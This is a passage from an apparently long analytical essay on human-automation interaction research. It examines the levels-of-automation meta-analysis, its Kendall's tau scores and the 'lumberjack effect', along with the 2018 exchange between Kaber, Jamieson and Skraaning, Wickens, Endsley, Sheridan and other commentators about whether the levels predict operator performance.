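Neither of the two experiments shows the harm starting at the boundary. The −.816 comes from the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which tested three aids and could therefore separate the steps. Students whose aid added a list of actions to the diagnosis had crossed the boundary, but they improved at manual control much as students with the diagnosis alone did. The drawback appeared only when the aid also carried out the actions. Manzey and colleagues concluded at the time that the diagnostic help had not prevented students from learning to diagnose faults, while the automatic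 control had tended to hold back their skill at controlling the system.

The −1 comes from an experiment with the same simulation and only two aids, one that gave a diagnosis and one that also carried out the repair steps. It did not test the aid that only recommends actions, so it cannot show whether the harm came from adding recommendations or from automating the repair. The experiment was mainly about sleep loss. Thirty-two engineering students worked once by day and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. Those who had used the more automated aid found the return to manual work harder at night than by day, while those with the diagnostic aid did not. The meta-analysis recorded this interaction between automation and tiredness simply as −1.

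The two experiments on wrong advice, by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira and her co-authors, provide better evidence for the boundary, but the −.90 does not include them. In those experiments, however, the aid kept running and misled people, and resisting bad advice is a different task from taking over after a breakdown. Also, in the spacecraft experiment, the aids that recommended actions did not lead more students to accept a wrong diagnosis.

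Onnasch and her co-authors advised designers who worry about the return to manual work to keep operators involved in both selecting and carrying out actions. The spacecraft and targeting experiments support involving operators in carrying out actions, but the return-to-manual scores give almost no support for involving them in selecting actions.

### A direction, but no size or shape

The researchers acknowledged that they had few experiments, could not measure the distances between degrees of automation, and could not say whether the trade-off was linear. They also looked for conditions that might change the trade-off, such as doing several tasks at once or having displays that make the automation's behaviour easier to follow, and found none apart from the boundary. They did not conclude that displays make no difference, because the comparison included too few experiments to have much statistical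 power. Participants' expertise made no visible difference either, but most participants were students, which Jamieson and Skraaning later objected to.

Ranks can support a claim about the direction of an effect. In these experiments, routine performance usually improved with more automation, while performance after a breakdown got worse more often than it got better. The finding about routine performance is solid, but the one about breakdowns is tentative.

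Tau does not show the shape of the trade-off. Suppose that people using three increasingly automated aids score 50, 49 and 48 when they work by hand after a breakdown, and that all the differences are significant. Tau is −1. It is also −1 if they score 50, 49 and 10, although performance now drops sharply at the last step instead of declining gradually. Tau also does not show at which step a drop occurred, since it is −.816 both for scores of 50, 10 and 10 and for scores of 50, 50 and 10.

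Yet the discussion in the meta-analysis contains two claims about how risk changes with automation: that every increase seems to add some risk, so no degree of automation is low enough to bring benefits without costs, and that the risk rises sharply at one boundary. Both can be true if risk rises throughout but faster at that boundary. However, an average tau of −.34 is equally consistent with recovery that stays level until the last step.

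A tau of −.34 does not mean that recovery gets 34 per cent worse, or that it gets worse in 34 per cent of cases. A designer weighing the time saved in routine work against the time lost after a failure needs both amounts in seconds, but step two replaced those times with ranks.

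## 2018: Kaber's opening paper and the case for discarding the models

David Kaber had helped produce much of the evidence on levels of automation, including the targeting and telerobot experiments he ran with Endsley. In his opening paper in the 2018 exchange, he criticised the models but did not give them up. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with most of his criticisms but thought these justified a harsher conclusion.

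### Kaber's case for refining the levels

In *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling*, Kaber objected mainly to what the subtitle calls the "presumptive aspects" of the frameworks. The frameworks rely on assumptions about how people will respond to a given type or level of automation, and experiments have not consistently found those responses. In his own targeting experiment, for example, students understood the situation better when the computer selected the options, but with the telerobot, awareness tended to fall as automation increased.

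Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber also questioned the theory behind the stages. A model of how one person takes in information, decides and acts may not describe what operators do in a complex system, where the outcome also depends on trust and teamwork. He wanted researchers to move away from artificial tasks and towards the problems designers of real systems face.

According to EE World, an engineering news site, the paper also notes conceptual criticisms that some levels should not be used at all, that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question. None of these criticisms is about prediction. A scale that does not identify who is responsible could still help predict how quickly operators will recover from a failure.

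Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the levels. He found them "handy", and he thought researchers had nothing better to offer designers and should hesitate to discard them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summed up the 2018 paper as a call for descriptive accounts of how people respond to various levels, which researchers could use to build detailed design frameworks.

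An ordinary level of automation specifies how tasks are divided between the person and the machine. A descriptive level would also specify how that division affects the person's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

His example was the scale of driving automation from SAE International, which sets standards for the vehicle industry. The scale has six levels, from no automation to full automation. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives under certain conditions and the person must take over on request. EE World reports that the person has more to do in Kaber's version of Level 3 than in SAE's, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings, monitoring the system and intervening.

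Kaber suggested projecting the consequences of a design from benchmarking or data on earlier versions of the system, then updating the projections once the new system is in operation. This is more practical than looking for laws that hold for every machine, but less general. A table of how drivers respond to Level 3 automation cannot be used to predict how a nuclear crew will respond to an automated start-up procedure.

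Jamieson and Skraaning were not impressed by the example of the SAE scale, which they regard as a simplification negotiated by its stakeholders. The scale leaves out automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the control of speed and steering, which SAE counts as part of driving. They accept that the simplification may be useful but question how well such a scale can support design specifications and regulation.

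Kaber's critics and defenders emphasised different parts of his complaint. Wickens wrote that Kaber was concerned about the model's usefulness in design. Jamieson and Skraaning focused on the inconsistent results, which they took as evidence that the model predicts poorly. They questioned how useful such a model could be.

### Data that may never exist

Jamieson and Skraaning start their argument with the data that prediction would require. In 1951 Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up a well-known list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. They also saw the need for a research programme to measure human performance, so that designers could compare people and machines properly. Jamieson and Skraaning share Price's doubt that such data will ever exist. They would welcome more, but cannot see how their field would find the resources to collect them.

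A rough calculation supports them. If each of the four stages can be manual, slightly automated or highly automated, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible designs. Testing each design with 64 different people, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation fairly reliably, would take 5,184 people for a single task. Five levels at each stage would give 625 designs and require 40,000 people. Kaber's finer levels would therefore make the shortage of data worse.

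Researchers could avoid testing every combination by measuring the effect of automating each stage separately and adding the effects together, but only if the effect of automating one stage does not depend on how the others are automated. There is evidence that it does depend on them. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a report for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which people supervised several simulated drones. When new targets came up, the participants assigned them to drones and then rerouted the drones. The researchers set the level of automation for each task to low or high.

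Participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. The same routing aid could therefore look better or worse depending on the aid for the task before it. Because participants had found the work fairly easy, the researchers ran a second experiment with a heavier load. Similar levels again gave better performance on several tasks. With mixed levels, people seemed more likely to act on a false belief about what the automation was set to do. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that the effects of a level of automation are even harder to predict when a job consists of many closely linked tasks.

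The lack of data is a strong objection to predicting the size of an effect for a new design, but a weaker one to the lumberjack effect, which is only about direction. If people have recovered more slowly after relying on more powerful aids across enough different systems, a designer can expect the same in a new one without calibrated data on every possible system.

Jamieson and Skraaning have another reason to doubt that any such pattern would carry over to complex work. They agree with Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* is about failures in high-risk technology, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. The behaviour of a complex system emerges from the way its parts interact, and they consider it essentially unpredictable. On this view, even a large number of laboratory results would not apply to a power station.

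Taken literally, this would also be a problem for Jamieson and Skraaning's preferred method. They build prototypes, test them in realistic simulators and try to extract design principles from the results. But a principle from one control room is useful only if designers can apply it to the next one. Their method therefore works only if complex systems are at least somewhat predictable, even if predictions from simple laboratory tasks fail.

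### The four experiments without students

Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that these four offer little evidence for a predictive model of complex work.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a real cockpit and the aircraft's behaviour. The pilots had to handle in-flight icing under time pressure and with uncertain information. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) examined how the reliability of a decision aid affects the performance and workload of en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports. The controllers did several tasks at once in a medium-realism simulator.

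The other two experiments were about supervising drones. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had each participant manage four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves. The participant monitored their progress, changed plans when something unexpected happened and, with most of the aids, gave the orders to arm and fire weapons. There were four aids, which the researchers matched roughly to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale:

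- **Manual:** a table of target times, expected arrivals and next actions.
- **Passive:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, with warnings about periods that would be too busy and recommendations for changing the schedule.
- **Super-active:** the timeline, with a computer that arms and fires weapons by itself unless the operator vetoes the action. The operator has up to 30 seconds' notice.

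Calhoun and colleagues (2009) studied drone route planning. Ruff and Calhoun appear to describe the same experiment, which compared three levels of automation with one or three drones and was also a first check that the simulation worked. Participants took *longer* to plan routes when automation was high, because the aid was imperfect and they spent time checking its suggestions.

The table gives these experiments' scores (Kendall's tau) in the meta-analysis. A positive score means the outcome rose with more automation, and a dash means the experiment has no score.

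| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder | Commercial pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Military personnel and students | 0 | – | 0 |
| Calhoun and colleagues | Military personnel new to the task | −.816 | – | 0 |

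The four experiments have 12 scores when workload and performance on secondary tasks are included, and ten of these are zero. Jamieson and Skraaning added a row for their own experiment, unpublished at the time, in which licensed nuclear operators had better awareness with more automation but performed no better in routine work.

The average score for routine performance is .05 in these four experiments and .66 in the twelve student experiments that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning remarked that removing the four would presumably make the model look better at predicting laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Removing them does make it look better, moving the overall average from .51 to .66 for routine performance, from −.34 to −.38 for return-to-manual performance, and from −.29 to −.40 for awareness.

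The meta-analysts had also asked whether expertise made a difference. Three of the experiments used experts in realistic simulations, and a fourth used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The meta-analysts reported that these differences did not change the trade-off, but they gave no figures for the comparison.

Sixteen experiments measured routine performance. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four of them, 52, or about 3 per cent, give an average as low as .05. The difference between the two groups is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, if the scores are taken at face value.

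However, all 52 of those combinations include the experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, which has the only negative score. Without it, the other three non-student experiments average .33. Of the 455 ways to choose three experiments from the 15 that are left, 11 per cent give an average that low, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

This matters because, as Jamieson and Skraaning themselves point out, the military personnel in that experiment were doing a task outside their expertise. Their slow route planning is a counterexample to the prediction that more automation improves routine performance. But it can be explained without reference to experience, since anyone might spend time checking an aid that makes mistakes. It also conflicts with the mechanism behind the lumberjack effect, in which people check a more automated aid less.

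The drone mission is also weak evidence about professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning describe its participants as active-duty military personnel, citing a personal communication from Cummings. But according to the article by Cummings and Mitchell, the 12 participants were a mix of undergraduates, graduate students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel. The researchers recruited them for their experience with drones, the military or flying, and gave them 90 minutes to two hours of training, less than the students in the spacecraft experiment received.

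Each of them completed two half-hour sessions, for a total of 24 sessions, or an average of six for each of the four aids. With so few sessions, there could easily be a large effect despite a score of zero. The ranking of the aids is also doubtful. The super-active aid carried out actions but, unlike the active aid, did not recommend changes to the schedule. It therefore did more than the active aid to carry out actions but less to help plan them, and the postulates of degree of automation do not rank aids that differ in this way.

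The zero score for awareness also leaves out signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking. Cummings and Mitchell report these signs among operators with the super-active aid. Errors from this bias could affect the score only if the difference between the aids was statistically significant, which is hard to show with 12 people.

Only two of the four experiments tested professionals on their own kind of work. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots score 1 for routine performance, and Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers score 0. Their average of .50 is almost exactly the average for all 16 experiments. Two scores are far too few to show that the model works for professionals, but they do not suggest that it fails for them.

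The more important prediction is about performance when automation fails. The four experiments provide only one score for return-to-manual performance, the controllers' zero, which means no deterioration. Three of the eight student experiments with such a score also showed no deterioration, so the controllers' score does not reveal a difference between professionals and students, and it could not have revealed one to the meta-analysts. Their finding that expertise made no difference reflects a lack of evidence, as does Jamieson and Skraaning's finding of little support for the model.

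The first row of the table has blank cells because the meta-analysis gave no score for Sarter and Schroeder's finding that inaccurate information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. That finding fits the lumberjack effect, and it comes from professionals in the most realistic simulator used in the four experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning took their scores from the meta-analysis, so their table omits the best evidence for the model among the four experiments.

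### Faulty concepts or too few facts

Kaber hoped that more detailed levels would lead to better predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted it and quoted Nehemiah Jordan's 1963 argument about dividing work between people and machines. Jordan wrote that when a science reaches a dead end despite hard and careful work, the likely cause is faulty concepts that prevent researchers from putting the facts in order, rather than a shortage of facts.

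They also turned one of Kaber's statements against him. He had written that descriptions of levels matter little for design if nobody can connect them to how people perform. Since he admitted that the predictions had been imprecise and unreliable, they thought he set a remarkably high threshold for rejecting the concept. They mocked the idea that the theory was still young, calling it a "65-year old infancy".

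Jamieson and Skraaning count from Fitts's list in 1951, but that list covered which jobs suit people and which suit machines, and had no ordered scale of levels. Sheridan and Verplank published their scale in 1978, and experiments that could test the lumberjack effect began only in the 1990s. So the theory had been under test for about 25 years when Jamieson and Skraaning wrote.

Jordan's argument works only if the research was good enough to detect a pattern if one existed. Jamieson and Skraaning say they see no systematic flaw in the research methods, so they blame the concepts. But small samples alone could explain much of the inconsistency. Even if the lumberjack effect were half a standard deviation in every system, most experiments with groups of 14 would fail to detect it, and their results would look inconsistent.

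This premise is also hard to reconcile with their complaint about students. If the experiments used the wrong people and the wrong tasks to show anything about complex work, then their results don't apply to complex work, whether they support the model or count against it. Evidence that the concepts are faulty has to come from realistic experiments, and there were very few of those in 2018.

Other evidence does point to a problem with the concepts. Some of the contradictory results were reversals, which are harder to attribute to a small sample than null results are. In the targeting experiment, students at the level called automated decision making understood the situation well but recovered badly, apparently because they were looking ahead in a queue. The definition of that level doesn't mention a queue. The result depended on a detail of the task that a finer scale of authority between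 person and machine would also have left out.

Kaber could answer that a descriptive framework is supposed to record such details, and that it could include them for a given car or control room. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that if researchers use a separate hierarchy for every stage and every function of the system, and let the levels change with circumstances, they risk describing unique situations instead of making general predictions. A designer would then have to test a new system to find out how people respond to it, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

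### Rejecting a model without a replacement

Kaber thought the field should be reluctant to drop the levels until it had a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning call this argument false and believe it holds back the search for alternatives. They say critics are entitled to reject a theory even if they have nothing better to offer.

A claim about the world that predicts no better than a coin toss is not worth keeping just because nobody has a better one. It may do harm if it makes people confident enough to skip a test. Jamieson and Skraaning are particularly concerned about safety-critical systems, where a designer might rely on a prediction from a levels-of-automation model and discover the mistake during an accident.

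For a designer choosing between two systems, whether a bad model is better than none depends on how bad it is. A rule that picks the better system 60 per cent of the time is poor, but the designer might do worse without it. To show that designers would lose nothing by giving up the model, someone would have to compare its predictions with what experienced designers expect without it. Jamieson and Skraaning do not make this comparison. Their evidence is that human factors models were of little use for predicting results in their own simulator studies over twenty years.

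They also object to research on levels for a reason that does not depend on prediction. In their view, it treats automation design as a matter of turning the level up or down and then measuring performance, awareness and workload. While working on ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, they encountered other questions. Should operators deal with many automated agents, each looking after a component or subsystem, or with a single agent for all of them? Should one crew member communicate with the agent, or should everyone share the job? Should the rest of the crew be able to follow the exchange?

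They found no useful guidance on these questions in the research on levels. This criticism would stand even if all four predictions of the lumberjack effect were true. But it shows that the model is incomplete, which is a reason to add other tools, not necessarily to discard the model. Jamieson and Skraaning also do not want to replace the model with another single idea. They expect trust and teamwork to matter, but warn that a theory built around either one alone would narrow design choices in the same way.

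### Airlines and drilling engineers

Jamieson and Skraaning also report two cases in which practitioners tried the levels and gave them up. One comes from *Operational use of flight path management systems* (2013), in which Abbott, McKenney and Railsback presented the findings of a US working group on flight-deck automation. The group learned that several airlines had written policies that arranged explicit levels of automation in a simple, rigid hierarchy. After using the policies in training and in flight, several of the airlines decided that no such hierarchy exists in the cockpit.

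The reason was that pilots can combine the system's features in many ways. An autopilot steers the aircraft, an autothrottle controls the engines, a flight director shows the pilot how to steer, and a flight management system works out the route. A pilot might use the autopilot but set the thrust by hand, or do the reverse. The airlines changed their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation, without assigning it to a level.

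This case bears on prediction because the lumberjack effect applies only when one can say which of two designs has more automation. Suppose an operator can switch each of a system's four features on or off independently, and there is no basis for counting one feature as more automation than another. One setting then clearly has more automation than another only if it turns on all the same features and at least one more. The 16 possible settings form 120 pairs, and this rule ranks 65 of them, or 54 per cent. With ten features, it ranks only 11 per cent.

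A real cockpit differs somewhat from this because its features partly depend on each other, and placing them at different stages would let the model rank some additional pairs. Still, the proportion of designs the model can compare shrinks quickly as systems become more complicated. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same problem with process plants, where protection systems, controllers, scripts and programs work together, and they call assigning such a plant to a level speculative. For much of this equipment, the lumberjack effect yields no falsifiable prediction.

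But the airlines had used the levels to give instructions, not to test how pilots perform, and they dropped the levels because the instructions did not fit the equipment. Their experience doesn't show whether a pilot who has been using both the autopilot and the autothrottle copes worse with a failure than one who has been using only the autothrottle. The model ranks those two settings, and its prediction about them could be true even though the airlines' policy was bad.

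The other case is from oil drilling. At a workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, presented Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the one by Endsley and Kaber. A technical section of the society had been considering levels of automation at its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone at the workshop found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the levels were an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

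This is evidence only about usefulness. The engineers did not report that the levels had led them to a false prediction, and Jamieson and Skraaning's account does not include what the engineers had tried to do with the levels. Silence after a workshop question is also a rough measure of opinion. But the engineers had spent several meetings on the concept, so they are unlikely to have dismissed it for lack of understanding.

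Other practitioners have found uses for the levels. SAE adopted its own scale, and Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that practitioners are split. More recently, *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper about an uncrewed naval vessel, used levels of automation as part of a shared language for designing teams of people and machines. Domain experts evaluated three patterns for dividing the work, two uniform and one that combined different levels at different stages of a decision. They thought the mixed pattern best reflected operational, regulatory and technological realities.

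These experts were able to describe a design using levels once they could set a different level for each stage. The airlines had trouble with a single scale for the whole cockpit. Both experiences are consistent with keeping levels as a way to describe parts of a system, but neither tested how people perform.

### The concession about simple work

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports using levels of automation to make valid, reliable and useful predictions about designs for simple work environments. But they criticize the meta-analysts for not warning readers against applying the results to complex work, for which there were few data.

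This is a larger concession than the title of their paper suggests. It may be too generous, since the evidence that more automation worsens recovery was tentative among students as well. The concession also weakens the argument that the concepts are faulty. If the levels predict performance in simple tasks, they must capture something about how people respond to automation, and the question becomes why complex work is different. Differences in practice, teamwork and the number of linked systems could each explain this, and each would call for a different change to the model.

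To apply the concession, designers would also need a way to tell simple work from complex work, and Jamieson and Skraaning do not give them one. They present the four experiments as findings from complex work environments, but they selected these experiments because the participants were not students, which does not establish how complex the work was. Their method counts the drone mission as complex, although some of its participants were students with two hours of training or less, and counts the life-support simulation as simple, although its operators had to deal with faults while keeping up with two other tasks.

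## 2018: the defence, the proposed alternatives and Kaber's reply

Jamieson and Skraaning's call to discard the levels was one of at least twelve commentaries on Kaber's paper. Three others came from Wickens, Endsley and Sheridan, who each had a stake in the concept. Wickens and Endsley kept the levels as a means of predicting performance, though each wanted to change the model around them. Sheridan did not claim that the levels predict performance.

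### Wickens: simplifying and elaborating the trade-off

Wickens argues in his abstract that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off model behind the lumberjack effect can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. This defence depends on the model's ability to predict, because knowing about the trade-off helps a designer only if it will occur in the system under design.

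In slides for NASA (2021), Wickens used a simplified version with two stages instead of four. The first stage is assessing the situation, and the second is deciding and acting. With three settings at each stage (manual, low and high), there are 9 possible designs instead of 81. Testing each design on 64 people would take 576 participants instead of 5,184, which partly answers the objection that the necessary data will never exist. The postulates of degree of automation also rank 32 of the 36 possible pairs of designs, but they still do not rank the hospital's diagnostic program, now written (2, 0), against its treatment program, (0, 1).

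The drawback of the two-stage model is that recommending an action and carrying it out now belong to the same stage. In the spacecraft experiment, the only sign of harm appeared when the aid also carried out the actions. The model can represent the move from recommending to carrying out as a higher level of deciding and acting, but this doesn't distinguish it from other rises in level, such as going from listing several treatments to recommending one.

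According to Kaber's summary, Wickens thinks the model must be elaborated to account for discontinuities, where performance jumps or drops between one level of automation and the next instead of changing steadily. Such a model could be more useful to a designer than a smooth curve because it could show how far one can automate before recovery suffers.

The model must specify in advance where the drop in recovery will occur. If an experiment compares five degrees of automation, a single sharp drop could occur at any of the four steps between them, and a model that allows for a drop at any step would fit all four possible results. The 2014 meta-analysis did specify a boundary, but its evidence for that boundary was poor.

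Wickens's NASA slides contain another elaboration, transparency. He states that displays showing what the automation is doing can reduce the problems that follow a failure, because they support situation awareness. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same automation with different displays, but they need to rate how transparent the displays are before seeing the results. Otherwise a defender could explain away any highly automated system that did no harm by calling its display transparent.

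### Endsley: level as one design choice among several

Endsley's commentary has the title *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. In Kaber's summary, she holds that the levels are useful but that designers need a model covering a broader range of factors. She had already proposed one, the human-autonomy system oversight model, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, a set of slides for a talk that April, lists the choices a designer makes:

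- **Level of automation:** how much the machine does in gathering and combining information, generating options, deciding and carrying out the task. The level can shift over time.
- **Span of control:** whether the automation handles one narrow task or a wide range of functions.
- **Granularity of control:** how detailed the person's instructions must be, from steering by hand, through programming a sequence or choosing a ready-made plan, to stating a goal.
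- **Robustness:** the range of conditions that the automation can sense, understand and handle.
- **Interface:** how well the displays let the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, and how well they support a return to manual control.

In her model, these choices affect oversight by changing where operators direct their attention and how engaged they are in the task.

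Endsley defends the models as predictive as well as useful. Her "automation conundrum" is the claim that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This repeats two predictions of the lumberjack effect and adds reliability as a separate cause. An experiment could test the addition by varying how often the automation fails while keeping the level of automation constant. The conundrum would be wrong if operators of the more reliable version noticed and handled a failure as well as operators of the less reliable one.

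The evidence for the wider model is the research used to build it, which Endsley describes as several decades of work on situation awareness, out-of-the-loop performance, monitoring and trust. Because the model summarises these known results, its agreement with them cannot show that it would predict new ones. The conundrum also conflicts with the awareness results of Endsley's own targeting experiment.

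The slides contain a partial answer to that conflict. Endsley gives "advanced queuing" its own label in her diagram of how levels affect engagement and workload, alongside the automation of separate stages. The ten levels in the targeting experiment did not include queuing, and including it makes the model fit that experiment better. It also means a designer has to know more than a system's level to get a prediction from the model.

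Endsley's most concrete figures are about self-driving cars. In California in 2017, Waymo's test cars travelled 5,596 miles per disengagement (a switch from automated to human driving), and Mercedes-Benz's travelled 4.5 miles. She gives a figure of 491,641 miles per crash for human drivers in the United States. The comparison is loose, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. The figures support her point that these cars still needed people who could intervene, but they don't measure how well people intervened or whether a higher level of automation made them worse at it.

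Adding factors also makes a failed prediction harder to recognise. If a highly automated system leaves its operators well informed, the reason could be a good interface, a fine-grained form of control or a narrow span. Unless the model specifies how much each factor contributes, a designer who raises the level of automation and improves the interface at the same time cannot use the model to predict whether awareness will rise or fall.

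### Sheridan: a scale without a science of design

Sheridan offered the least support for prediction. In his commentary, as quoted by EE World, he argues that a science of dividing functions between people and machines for system design may be "an unachievable objective". He expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, a critique of the US categories for automated vehicles, Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan as adding that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He had made the same point about the 1978 report in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. This is a fair answer to critics who blame that report for failing to guide designers, but it does not apply to the 2000 model, which Sheridan and his co-authors did offer as a guide to design. Jamieson and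 Skraaning mainly object to using levels for that purpose.

Sheridan is left defending the scales only as descriptions. A scale can remind designers that there are options between manual and automatic, even if it does not identify the best one. To choose a design, he relies on building prototypes and trying them out, much as Jamieson and Skraaning do. His argument does not depend on the lumberjack effect, and he gives no evidence for it.

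A scale can suit its setting badly even when it is used only for description. According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan used the categories for automated vehicles as an example. The US road safety agency had taken these categories from SAE. Under SAE's standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", based on the manufacturer's design intent for each feature. Two cars with the same level may therefore make different demands on their drivers, which limits what anyone can predict from the level alone.

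Canellas and Haga nevertheless make a prediction from one of these levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver supervises, judges when the automation is appropriate and takes over immediately if necessary. They argue that people cannot monitor a car this way for long, so drivers will lose awareness and crashes will follow. They think manufacturers could have foreseen the fatal crashes of such cars and may be liable for them.

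They want regulators to reconsider the levels, but like the model's defenders, they reason from a division of labour to its effect on people. Their evidence linking Level 2 to the crashes is a weak test of the lumberjack effect. All five fatal Tesla crashes they count happened at Level 2, but they give no crash rates for cars with less automation, and Level 2 was the highest level many states allowed without formal regulation.

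### Miller: what a label leaves out

Christopher Miller objected to dividing designs into levels at all. In his abstract, reproduced on the research index ScienceGate, he describes the relationship between people and automation as a continuous space with many dimensions. A scheme of levels divides this space into blocks and treats everything inside a block as alike.

Miller's counterexample is an e-mail filter. A typical filter might delete some messages unseen, move others to a junk folder and ask the user about the rest, so no single level of automation describes all of it. Miller argues that assigning a level to each information-processing stage of each component would still misrepresent what the filter does and how it interacts with its users.

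Whether this matters for prediction depends on how much designs vary within a level. Miller's earlier report, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, had defined a level as a label for a range of relatively homogeneous relationships between people and automation. Suppose operators take 20 to 80 seconds to recover at one level, depending on the design, and 30 to 90 seconds at the next. The average is 10 seconds longer at the higher level, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But the choice of design within a level can change recovery time by 60 seconds, six times as much, so a designer who knows only the level can predict very little about recovery time.

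Miller accepts that leaving out detail can be productive in science when it removes distractions and leaves the causes visible. But he thinks researchers do not yet know enough about automation to tell which details are distractions. In his view, they therefore need better models before they can construct good levels, and Kaber's plan to build design frameworks on more detailed levels has the order wrong.

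The order may not be that strict. Researchers have to group designs before they can compare them, and they can change the groups when the results don't fit. Through the experiments, researchers had already found candidates for such a change, including queuing and the difference between an aid that waits for confirmation and one that acts unless someone objects. Miller's argument is still a reason not to treat any current set of levels as finished.

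### Interdependence between people and machines

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich wanted designers to start from how people and machines depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already complained in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that existing approaches to teamwork between people and machines all use levels of autonomy as both the benchmark for a machine's performance and the criterion for dividing tasks.

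Their alternative is coactive design. As Kaber summarises it, designers define the automation by its interaction with people and analyse the interdependencies between the two to decide what to automate. A level of automation can miss some of these interdependencies. For example, an infusion pump's level specifies its authority over the dose, but not that the nurse may need a warning before the pump changes the dose, or that the pump's program may need to take account of a drug the nurse has just given by hand.

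Ruff and Calhoun's drone experiments give the premise some support, because the effect of automating one task depended on how automated the next task was. But the experiments did not test whether designers who use coactive design make better predictions. Coactive design also requires a planned workflow and data on what each person and machine can do.

In a passage that Canellas and Haga quote, John Lee makes the related argument that handing a function to a machine creates new functions for the people who manage the automation, so the machine does not simply replace a person. A paper from MIT's AgeLab, *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, lists some of these new functions for drivers: learning when each automated feature works, judging the computer's solutions, staying attentive through routine periods and keeping up manual skills. If Lee is right, ranking designs by how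 much work the machine takes over is a poor guide to how much work people still have to do. He proposed network analysis, which maps how people, machines and their surroundings constrain one another.

Neelam Naikar objected that a level describes who does what at one moment, while real systems change over time. She proposed diagrams of who *can* do what, so that designers can see where people and machines could take over each other's work. The diagrams show which arrangements are possible, but not how well operators would perform in each.

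### Expertise, field data and adaptation

According to Kaber, Missy Cummings considered the levels useful only for classifying systems. *Informing Autonomous System Design Through the Lens of Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Behaviors* (Cummings, 2018) relates a task's suitability for automation to expertise and uncertainty. She built on Jens Rasmussen's 1983 distinction between practised skills, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge in unfamiliar situations. An earlier article on the same framework, *Man versus machine or man + machine?*, recommends automating skills if the sensors are good enough, and combining people and computers for the rest. This predicts where machines will fall short, but not how quickly a person will recover when they do.

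Catherine Burns agreed with Kaber. In *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), she called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and studies of automation in everyday use. She saw an opportunity in the large amounts of data that modern systems collect. She also proposed combining degree of automation with cognitive work analysis, a method of mapping a job's demands and constraints. This work could supply the data that prediction needs, but in the abstract she only proposes it.

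Alex Kirlik focused on how people adapt to automation, for example by settling for a solution that is good enough. Two designs at the same level of automation could then produce different behaviour because their users had found different shortcuts. Kirlik wanted models and interfaces that account for such behaviour. This can help designers predict performance only if they can foresee the shortcuts before the system is in use.

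### No contest between predictions

To compare the frameworks fairly, researchers would give the same new designs to groups using different frameworks. Each group would predict which designs leave operators better informed or quicker to recover. The researchers would then test the designs on operators and count each group's correct predictions. Neither the commentators' abstracts nor Kaber's summaries of nine commentaries mention such a comparison, and several of the alternatives would not produce predictions to compare.

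The comparison would have to be large. Suppose one framework correctly predicts the better of two designs 60 per cent of the time, a rival does so 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Researchers would then need about 150 pairs of designs for an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference between the frameworks. The meta-analysts had found only 18 usable experiments from more than two decades of research.

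Designers therefore have no reason to expect more accurate predictions from the alternatives. Their advocates have a better case when they claim that the levels leave out important questions, such as what an operator needs to know about the machine's next action. A method can be worth using if it helps designers raise such questions early, even if they need a prototype to answer them.

Researchers were still looking for better methods in 2025. *Function Allocation* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, presents initial findings from a systematic review of research on dividing work between people and machines, including Fitts's list and levels of automation. Its stated aim is to find techniques that give designers "more than mere descriptions" of human and machine roles.

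### Kaber's reply: a method for each phase

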